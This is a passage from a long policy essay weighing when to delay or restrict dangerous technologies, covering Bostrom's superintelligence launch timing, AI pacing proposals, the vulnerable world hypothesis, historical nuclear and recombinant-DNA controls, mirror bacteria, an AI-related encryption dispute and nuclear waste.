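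Aversion to risk favours waiting. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although the toss wouldn't change their life expectancy. Bostrom uses a fairly mild degree of aversion, taken from research in health economics. It lengthens many of the delays but only moderately reduces the risk people accept when they launch.

Bostrom also considers how the interests of living people conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to people who are badly off favours an earlier launch. Someone who thinks a person has had a full life by seventy would want a much later launch. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that years after seventy seem less valuable mainly because old people are often ill or lonely.

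A medical breakthrough could make a long delay much less harmful. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting fifty years would harm them less than waiting ten years does now. Readers of the paper objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, although it is the main alternative way to save the people he is counting.

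### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause before fully deploying it. Until it exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work, but after that they can test it directly and use its abilities in their research. Bostrom expects this research to progress very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for perhaps another year, and much more slowly after that.

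Suppose research on weaker systems cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, while research on the finished system halves it in six months. Halving the risk before the system exists would take about six and a half years, during which about 15% of people now alive would die. Only about 1% would die during the six months needed to halve it afterwards. In many of Bostrom's scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years, and in some it is worth speeding up the earlier work to reach the period of faster risk reduction sooner.

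A pause also gives people time to learn whether the system is dangerous. Suppose the launch risk is equally likely to be 10% or 80%, and the system is as likely to fail a test as it is to fail at launch. The average risk is 45% before the test, about 23% after a pass and about 72% after a failure. Developers should therefore plan how to respond to test results instead of fixing a launch date. Bostrom points out that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

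He lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide that pausing is pointless and refuse to do it again when it would help. It could drive the work into secret or military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead for safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead is currently only a few months, so the pause would be short. Governments could impose a longer one, but with a greater risk of leaving it in place too long. The enforcement powers needed for an international ban would create other dangers. Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

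### Who gets a say

Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for later, which Häggström calls a kind of "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies that readers may take from his calculations. Häggström argues that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when superintelligence might arrive before they publish the rest.

Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what living people want. He expects that most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for the prospect of living to 1,000. He is guessing about public opinion, but the surgery analogy does leave out the fact that surgeons ask their patients for consent. He thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban.

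Bostrom has answered similar complaints from readers by saying that it is worth working out what different moral views imply. He adds that his earlier papers did this for the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments make decisions. Governments spend much more on their present citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change. One reader replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive is content.

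Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of universal death could also stand for the expected share of people who die. The go/no-go calculation then gives the same answer for a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone as for a scheme that is certain to kill 97% of people and extend the lives of the other 3%. Almost everybody would find the scheme horrific. The reader argued that the launch is even worse for anyone who cares at all about later generations, because the scheme's survivors could have children.

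Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models take more into account. He added that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the scheme would produce terrible inequality between those who died and those who lived. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they depend on considerations that his models leave out. The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is also weaker when a company chooses to launch a system knowing that it may kill everyone.

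A third reader calculated how much the dates depend on ignoring later generations. If the launch risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best date for living people is 8 months away and gives them an average of about 1,120 years of life. If they would give up a tenth of that for later people, they could wait 11 years. The launch risk would then be about 6% instead of 19%, and they could still expect about 1,008 years. The reader chose the figure of a tenth arbitrarily, but even modest concern for later people can lengthen the wait from months to years.

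### A ban with no end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that launching a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would forbid countries from building superintelligence or permitting work that brings it materially closer. Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

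They don't expect the ban to last forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, also on the website, predicts that researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI, or that somebody would get around the controls. It also says that humanity's descendants deserve to explore the stars and become whatever they wish. The ban is supposed to buy time for a different way of solving the problem.

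Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to use biotechnology to make some people much more intelligent. *Why would making humans smarter help?* compares today's AI researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell knowing how to make gold from merely feeling that they knew. Scientists usually discover such mistakes by failing and trying again, but a failed attempt at superintelligence might leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann would know when they didn't understand something. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* suggests that even if such people couldn't make superintelligence safe, they might design better treaties and institutions.

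The enhanced researchers would need years or decades, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the plan could work during a race to build AI. They are also unsure it would work at all, and want people to explore other approaches too.

Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal is one of the most urgent measures suggested for AI, and it also depends heavily on trusting successors. They don't think today's researchers can solve the problem, so they would leave it to people who may not have been born yet and whose abilities are unproven. Those people would also have to be kind enough to use their abilities for everyone's benefit. In the meantime, several generations of governments might have to enforce the ban.

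Suppose launching today carries a 95% risk, and that after thirty years without progress, enhanced researchers cut the risk by 20% a year for twenty years, to about 1%. On Bostrom's assumptions about lifespans, people now alive can expect an average of 70 years if somebody launches today and about 425 if everybody waits, although only 29% of them would live to see the launch. A person who cares only about the living could therefore support a fifty-year ban. But if the enhanced researchers achieve nothing and somebody still launches after fifty years, waiting lowers the average to about 49 years. The case for the ban depends on what one predicts the successors will achieve, as well as on how much one values them.

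Somebody would also have to decide when to end the ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a similar agreement led by the United States and China. It would last until people could develop AI without risks such as extinction and misuse. This is more sensible than choosing a date in advance, but governments may never agree that the condition has been met. Bostrom suggests that delay could also become endless if the people in charge are always healthy adults with decades left to live, because each new group may have its own reasons to wait.

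### What economic growth can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long people should keep using AI before they stop. He assumes that each year of use makes everyone richer but also carries the same small chance of extinction.

Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile if people value a 10% rise in income more than avoiding a 1% chance of death, which is true while they value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly income. If they value it at six times their income today, using AI is worthwhile for now. As they get richer, extra money matters less to them and survival matters more, so they eventually reach the point where they should stop.

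When they should stop using AI depends on the curvature of utility. If the curvature is 1, they should use AI for 40 years, with a total extinction risk of about 33%. If it is 2, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Economists disagree about the curvature by at least this much.

Bostrom adds in his summary of the paper that people should accept much more risk if AI also lowers ordinary death rates. A rich person has little use for more money but may still want many more years of life. The case for accepting high risks therefore depends far more on medicine than on economic growth.

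In a 2025 paper, Jones asked how much to spend on making AI safer. He found that spending at least 1% of national income a year could be justified without giving any weight to future generations.

### Slowing down without stopping

Gan draws on two proposals from 2026 that would slow the leading AI companies without banning their work. The AI Futures Project published *How to Pace the US Frontier* in August, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September.

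The AI Futures Project lists four options. A government could temporarily stop companies from improving their best models and have them use all their computing power to serve customers. It could require minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%. It could make companies use nine-month-old models for their AI research. Or it could cap the existential risk each company creates, for example at 1% a month, with independent assessors estimating the risk.

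Competition from a rival country limits how long a delay can last. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. Amodei thinks slowing down could provide a year or two for safety research and testing.

Gan asks whether a government can promise both a limit on monthly risk and a limit on delay. In his scenario, companies working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. The government caps the risk at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% in total, and allows at most twelve months of delay.

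Without any safety research, merely having the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If they used all the available computing power and were as productive as Gan assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them about 17 months, which is within the 30-month limit on development. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the time limit.

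Gan's plan to put safety research first can keep both if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. Companies' computing power quadruples in the first year of safety research, so they can then follow the original development path with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The plan's 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, assumes that productivity meets this minimum.

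Under this plan, customers would lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years, and they would get nothing for the first 30 months. If the government could be sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, another plan would reduce the loss to 4.1% with the same 8% risk.

Gan has no measurement of productivity, so he assumes that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. He worked backwards to this number from the AI Futures Project's judgement that independent assessment and a risk cap could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The 75% is also a judgement, and in surveys, AI researchers' median estimates for similar outcomes are 5% to 10%. Gan finds that the productivity needed stays the same if the starting risk and the cap fall in proportion, but changes if research has a weaker effect on risk.

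If safety research is less productive than assumed, a cap on risk lengthens the delay, whereas fixed shares of computing power keep the delay predictable but let the risk vary. At half the assumed productivity, staying under the cap would take 25 months of delay. At a quarter, it would take 52 months, and the rival would have caught up long before then. If safety research achieved nothing, fixed shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies would spend longer operating dangerous models.

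A monthly cap can also sound much safer than it is. A risk of 4.9% a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, which is higher than the risk at full speed. Gan's plan is far safer than that because the risk stays well below the cap most of the time. A limit on the total risk would make it clearer how much danger a plan allows.

Gan's results also test Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. Under the scenario's basic assumptions, a twelve-month pause for safety research works best at the beginning, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. This is because knowledge gained early protects every later model, and early models are less dangerous to keep. A later pause is better if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learn early is useless later. The best pause then starts after about nine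 months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate one. Whether Bostrom's advice is right depends on how well safety methods carry over to stronger systems, and on whether developers can keep a finished system safely contained while they study it.

### Signs of a wasted delay

Binder's rule gives a minimum rate of progress for a delay to be worthwhile. The launch risk has to fall each year by at least:

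m × (1 − P) ÷ P

If the launch risk is 20% and the existential hazard is 0.1% a year, the launch risk has to fall by 0.4% of its current level each year to justify further delay. With a hazard of 1%, it has to fall by 4% a year, and on a person-affecting view with a death rate of 2.5%, by 10%. The required rate rises as the technology gets safer. At a launch risk of 2% and a hazard of 0.1%, it is about 5% a year.

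To measure this progress, assessors should estimate two launch risks each year, one for the technology as it was when the delay began and one for the improved version. They need both because good research can reveal that a technology is more dangerous than people thought. Suppose they put the launch risk at 20% when the delay begins. A year later, they put the risk of the improved version at 24%, but they now think the original version had a 30% risk. By these later estimates, the year's work has removed a fifth of the danger, even though the estimated launch risk has risen.

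If the government plans to launch in eight years, then three years later it should expect to wait about five more. If it still expects to wait eight, either the research isn't working or the government has learned something that changes the calculation, and it should be able to say which. A launch date that stays the same after a system repeatedly fails its tests is just as worrying, because it suggests that nobody is using the results.

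Some waste is visible much sooner, in how companies use their computers. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed if companies use all their computing power to serve customers during a pause, and at more than twice its usual speed if they move the computing power they had used to build stronger models to safety research. The government should also watch for the same dangerous work continuing in secret or in another country, because people then lose the benefits of the technology without being any safer from it.

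When a delay is being wasted, it is sometimes better to speed up the research than to end the delay. The rule treats the rate of progress as fixed, but a government can often raise it by hiring better researchers or giving them access to the actual system. If the launch risk is 50% and research has stalled because nobody is paying for it, the government should fund the research before it considers a launch.

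## Securing an outcome now and what it can cost

A delay works only while everyone who could launch the technology is willing to wait. A government that doesn't expect them to keep waiting can try to make a catastrophe impossible with a ban, inspectors or a police force able to stop anyone from causing one. The case for starting now is that such institutions take years to build, and that nobody can try again after an existential catastrophe. But an institution strong enough to prevent one may also be able to keep its power after the danger has passed.

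### Giving more weight to the worse forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued for protection in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He thought that when experts disagree about where a powerful technology will lead, we should act on the worse forecast, even if it is no more likely than the better one. He recommended a "heuristics of fear", in which people imagine a possible disaster to find out what they most need to protect.

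Jonas's argument is partly practical. Natural evolution proceeds in small steps, so most of its mistakes stay small, while engineers can change the whole world within decades. People also find it hard to give up a technology once they depend on it. But his main point is that nobody may gamble with everything other people have. Almost every action puts something of other people's at risk, so banning all such risks would be absurd. A gamble on extinction, however, stakes everything that belongs to people who can't agree to the bet. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his conclusion that humanity's existence must never become "a stake in the hazards of action". Jonas allowed leaders to risk everything to prevent a still greater evil, but never to make a tolerable life better.

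Suppose a new drug would save a million lives, but producing it carried a 1 in a billion chance of human extinction. The expected loss is eight lives if we count only the 8 billion people now alive, so the drug is well worth producing. But if we count 10^16 future lives, the expected loss is ten million, which is more than the drug would save. Jonas would refuse the drug either way, because humanity can survive without it.

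His rule doesn't help when every option could end in ruin, so someone still has to compare how likely each outcome is. For example, a ban on dangerous virus research might prevent an engineered pandemic, but it might also leave doctors without a vaccine for a natural one.

Jonas doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices needed to prevent an ecological disaster, and he considered whether a well-meaning tyranny might do better, even by deceiving the public. Critics have called this authoritarian, but defenders read it as another use of fear, meant to make people change voluntarily before somebody forces them to.

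### When destruction becomes cheap

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, because making a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. In that case, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If a government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have tried to guess why, and some would have succeeded.

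The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have widely varied motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as at least 15% of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade, which is a much lower bar than existential risk. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

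| Bostrom's type | How the harm comes about | His example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people who want it can cause it | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| Type 2a | Powerful states gain by using destructive weapons | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | An authority that can bind states |
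| Type 2b | Many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | An authority that can bind states, sometimes with policing |
| Type 0 | People use a technology in good faith and it has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More study before anyone tries it |

The hidden flaw is more plausible than it sounds. Before the first nuclear test, physicists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. In 1954 American scientists predicted that another test would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misunderstood how one form of lithium would behave.

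Bostrom's most drastic proposal responds to the possibility that mass destruction could become easy. He thinks more than one person in a million may be willing to commit mass murder whatever the punishment, which means more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Persuading half of them not to might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because many black balls would need only a handful of users to cause a catastrophe.

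Bostrom therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a collar with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers intervene. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. If a single state refused to join, a pathogen made there could still kill billions, so some worldwide authority would have to make every state take part.

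Bostrom also explains why building a surveillance system might not be able to wait. A laboratory could publish a discovery one week and a blogger could explain how to misuse it the next, while the system would take many years to build. International agreements can take decades, and the Cold War powers failed to get rid of most of their weapons even though both accepted that the danger was real. Bostrom suggests building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that even this would make oppression more likely, and he does not say whether, overall, it should be done.

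The system would also have to be almost perfect. If 8,000 people each made one attempt and officers stopped 99.9% of the attempts, eight would succeed. That rate might be good enough against bombs that each destroy one city, but one successful attack with a pathogen would be too many. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 8,000 attempts, officers could miss only about 1 in 76,000. Surveillance could also drive some people to the extremism it is supposed to detect, and it does little to prevent war between states.

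In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson replies that nobody has produced data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", so policies designed for unlikely extremes may work badly in ordinary life. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a steady trend, since one discovery would be enough. But without a trend, the argument gives little idea of how likely that discovery is, and a mere possibility is a weak reason to make everyone wear a surveillance collar.

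Bostrom lists less intrusive measures for dangers that people can foresee. Governments could check the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody needs a machine at home. Researchers could also develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones. These measures leave the world exposed to dangers that nobody foresaw, but they require much less power over ordinary people.

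### Threatening war to control the bomb

People in 1945 could reasonably think that the world had only a few years to bring nuclear weapons under control, since only one country had them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell published *The Bomb and Civilization* within two weeks of Hiroshima. According to a chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, he wrote to a friend on 1 September that preventive war was the only way to save the world, but that he would never advocate it.

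American officials first offered to put atomic energy under international control. In March 1946, a committee whose advisers included Robert Oppenheimer reported that inspections alone could never keep the world safe, because the same mines and plants serve both power stations and bombs. It proposed that an international authority own or run all the dangerous mines and plants and spread them over many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would know long before it had an arsenal.

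The financier Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June. Violators would face punishment that no country could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only when the controls were working. Baruch feared an agreement that countries could break without consequences. The Soviet Union feared that an American majority would control its industry while America kept the bomb, and proposed that all countries destroy their weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. Either plan required one side to trust the other when it was weakest. In December the United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

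Russell supported this kind of control but wanted it to go further. The Spectator (1947) reported that he dismissed resolutions against the bomb as "futile" and thought that only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could prevent its use in wartime. In an Amsterdam lecture that October, which a newspaper reported as *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes*, he had predicted that if war broke out after the Soviet Union built up a store of bombs, Soviet troops would occupy the Continent and American troops would occupy Britain. Each side would bomb the territory the other held, and little would remain of Western Europe but military outposts.

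In a letter to Walter Marseille of 5 May 1948, Russell recalled urging countries that favoured control to form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it joined them and admitted inspectors. Scholars who defend him point out that the threat was conditional, and that in public he presented it as likely to work without a war. In private he had become less hopeful, and told Marseille that he didn't expect the Russians to yield without fighting, and that a war would be worth it even if they overran Western Europe.

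This reasoning has some force. Suppose the threat had a 50% chance of starting a war that killed 50 million people, and a later nuclear war would kill a billion. The threat would then save lives on average if it lowered the chance of the later war by more than 2.5 percentage points. But that assumes victory would end the danger permanently. If the victors quarrelled or a defeated Russia rebuilt, the war would have killed 50 million people and only delayed the later one. The United States also had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, which few people outside the government knew.

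No government made the threat, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Russell was right that the opportunity would soon disappear, but wrong to think that losing it left no tolerable future. Luck has helped prevent nuclear war since, however. By 1958 he was president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, and the following year he admitted in a television interview that he had once favoured the threat. People who fight a war to meet a deadline can't undo it if they later change their minds, as Russell did.

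### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists gave up much less to handle a smaller danger. By 1974 they could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, and some feared creating a microbe that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July of that year, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. The letter also called for a conference, so from the start scientists could foresee an end to the pause.

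About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. Harmless work needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice, riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, after experiments suggested the danger was smaller than people had feared.

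The pause could end safely because researchers could study the danger a little at a time, in bacteria they had deliberately weakened. Few laboratories had the skills to break the pause, and most of those depended on public funders who could enforce the rules that followed. If the pause had become a permanent ban, patients would have gone without the human insulin that companies began making commercially with bacteria in 1982. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later called it a mistake. He may have been right about the danger, but nobody knew that in 1974, and the pause lasted only seven months.

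### Mirror bacteria

Biologists now face a danger they can't test in the same way. Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but living things use almost entirely one form. In principle, scientists could build a bacterium from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against doing so in *Science* and published a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recounts that several of them had seen making such an organism as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds.

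Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. It would have fewer usable nutrients, but some nutrients have no handedness, and engineers could equip it to use others. In slides for the National Academies, the scientists judged that countermeasures were possible but probably couldn't prevent widespread harm. Nobody has observed any of this, because no mirror organism exists. According to kz24.news, a Russian-language site, British science advisers have said that the reversed structure might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect cells.

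The ban that the scientists want would sacrifice little. It would let researchers continue to develop mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs, and the scientists see few benefits that only a whole mirror organism could provide. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they don't believe anyone is now trying to make one. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) puts its creation perhaps ten to thirty years away.

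By late 2026 the warning had led to many meetings but few rules. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) found in July, in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, that governments had not yet set out any policy. The same month, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, argued in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* for acting before the first mirror organism exists. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, their reasons are that there may be few warning signs and that containment may become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds. They want the United States to work openly with China, because the materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy to work, and an agreement among allies alone could start a race.

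The hardest part is deciding where permitted research ends. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to make proteins, would be very useful for producing mirror drugs, but building one would also be one of the main steps towards a mirror cell. A ban on finished organisms alone might come too late, while banning every useful component would give up many of the benefits that the scientists want to keep.

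### The dispute over encryption

Research that reveals a weakness in encryption also gives people time to protect themselves. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

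*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* (HeadTopics) reports that the National Security Agency wanted to limit such research to small teams that coordinated closely with it. On 2 December the agency publicly urged that national security systems move to post-quantum cryptography immediately.

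The companies announced no pause. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and added safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They also moved up the date for replacing their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be continuing their tests.

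The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and cooperation with security agencies but opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust a code because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. No one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

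Rivals can make a discovery themselves or steal it, and Goldwasser's argument applies mainly to those who make it themselves. Suppose replacing the vulnerable encryption takes two years, and a rival has a 20% chance of finding the weakness independently in that time. Suppose also that restricting access to a small team cuts the chance of theft from 15% to 5%. The total chance of exposure then falls from 32% to 24%. Stopping the research completely could lower it to 20% at best, because thieves could still take what the companies have already found. It would also keep the companies from finding other weaknesses before an enemy does. On these invented numbers, most of the benefit comes from restricting access, which both sides support.

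The week also showed how secrecy makes such measures hard to judge. On 30 November Anthropic published separate results about post-quantum codes, which outside cryptographers could examine. Knodel (2026) explains in *How to Respond Not if but When* that the cryptographers found no practical break. Outsiders can't check the withheld findings in the same way, so they have to take the government's and the companies' word for how serious those findings are.

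### Protection that outlives the danger

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined the worst result of protective power, lasting totalitarian rule. Totalitarian governments have usually softened or collapsed after a leader died and the successors no longer believed in the system. People living under them could also see that freer countries were richer. Caplan feared that future rulers could live much longer or screen their successors for loyalty, and that a world government would leave people no freer country to compare with their own.

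He guessed that there is a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and at 25% if it falls to one. The exact numbers mean little, but the gap between them is a large added risk that supporters of a world authority should take into account.

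In the invented case, the chance of ruin with no remedy is about 10% over fifty years and about 86% over a thousand years. Suppose a permanent world authority would remove that danger but bring Caplan's 25% chance of lasting tyranny, and that such a tyranny would be as bad as extinction. Creating the authority would then be worse than not creating it if the complete remedy arrives in fifty years, but better if no remedy ever arrives, so justifying it requires evidence that the danger is permanent.

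The usual reply is that governments can limit protective powers, make them expire and submit them to independent review. For about three centuries the Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and they gave up the office. But the limit held only while others could enforce it. Sulla took the post without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

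Modern expiry dates have a mixed record too. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed sixteen surveillance provisions that would expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. The expiry date on another forced further votes, and Congress renewed it several times before the public learned in 2013 that the National Security Agency was using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Voters couldn't object to the programme until they knew about it, and Congress ended it two years after they found out.

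Secrecy raises the same problem with AI. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the government's work on encryption. Officials may have good reasons to keep a model's abilities secret, but they could still publish how many models they have delayed, for how long and under what legal power.

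Limits and expiry dates work best when the danger is known. They work poorly for Bostrom's surveillance system because it has to be ready for an invention nobody has thought of, so its supporters could always say it is too early to dismantle. This is a strong reason to prefer his narrower measures until there is evidence of a particular black ball.

### Later people have to keep the ban

Declaring a ban permanent doesn't make it last. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors to detect it. The 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons had an initial term of 25 years and continues because its members chose in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. North Korea has since announced its withdrawal and tested a bomb.

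A ban on mirror bacteria would need the same continuing support in every country able to make them. If one such country had a 1% chance each year of giving up the ban, it would have about a 61% chance of still keeping the ban after fifty years. If ten countries each had that 1% chance and decided independently, the chance that all of them would still be keeping it would be less than 1%. A country that gave up the ban might not make the organism, and a serious warning could persuade all ten to keep the ban. But people who try to settle the matter now still rely on later generations to pay inspectors and resist the temptation to make the organism, because of a danger they may never have seen.

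Their task may also get harder. As biologists learn to build ordinary cells from scratch, a small team could become able to make a mirror cell. If a ban held for thirty years and then failed, people would face a cheaper and more widespread technology, with no better defences against it unless they had used the time to develop them.

### Questions for a proposed measure

A government considering a protective measure should ask whether an inspector could tell forbidden work from permitted work. If not, it will have to control much more than the dangerous work, as Oppenheimer and his colleagues concluded about atomic energy. It should also ask who would ignore the measure, since a pause that only careful researchers observe lets others take the lead.

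The government should also decide what will end the measure. The moratorium before the Asilomar conference worked partly because the conference came soon and scientists could test the danger. It may be impossible to show that mirror bacteria are safe enough without making one, so a ban that waits for proof of safety could last forever. If the government intends a permanent ban, it should say so and hold regular votes on whether the reasons for it still apply.

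The rule for lifting a measure can matter as much as the measure itself. Suppose twenty governments enforce a ban, and each has a 90% chance of recognising when it is safe to end it and a 5% chance of wanting to end it too soon. If all twenty must agree, there is only about a 12% chance that they will end it when it is safe. If any one of them can end it alone, there is a 64% chance that at least one will do so too soon. Requiring fourteen votes almost eliminates both mistakes, if the governments judge independently. The people who exercise the emergency powers shouldn't cast the deciding votes, because they have the most to lose when the emergency ends.

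Finally, the government should prepare in case the measure lapses unexpectedly. A pause on encryption research can lapse without much harm once people have replaced the vulnerable codes, so every month spent replacing them makes the pause less necessary. No comparable step would yet let a ban on mirror bacteria lapse with as little harm, so the ban's supporters should pay for detectors, treatments and ways to protect crops while it holds, as long as that research doesn't bring anyone closer to making the organism.

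## Handing a danger on: the case of nuclear waste

Used nuclear fuel stays dangerous for longer than any government or written language has lasted, so people in the distant future will inherit it whatever anyone decides today. Governments can still choose the form in which they pass it on. Finland has dug a repository where it plans to bury its fuel for good. The United States keeps its fuel in temporary stores that need constant looking after, mainly because its plan for a repository failed.

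### How long the danger lasts

The world's reactors have produced about 400,000 tonnes of used fuel. The American share, more than 90,000 tonnes, would fit on a football field in a pile less than ten yards high. Whitlock, in *Deep geological repositories for used nuclear fuel* (2022), sees this small volume as an opportunity, because compact waste that stays in one place is much easier to manage than waste that spreads through air and water.

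The fuel contains many radioactive substances, which decay at very different rates. Half of any quantity of caesium-137 decays in about 30 years, so about a thousandth remains after 300 years. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to halve, so about 99% remains after 300 years and about 6% after 100,000. For the first few centuries, the main danger comes from being near the fuel. After that, the main danger comes from swallowing or inhaling radioactive material from it, so the aim is to keep that material out of water and food.

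Because the danger fades gradually, people disagree about how long the waste has to stay isolated. *Intergenerational Ethical Issues and Communication Related to High-Level Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tondel and Lindahl, 2019) uses 100,000 years, while German law requires a million.

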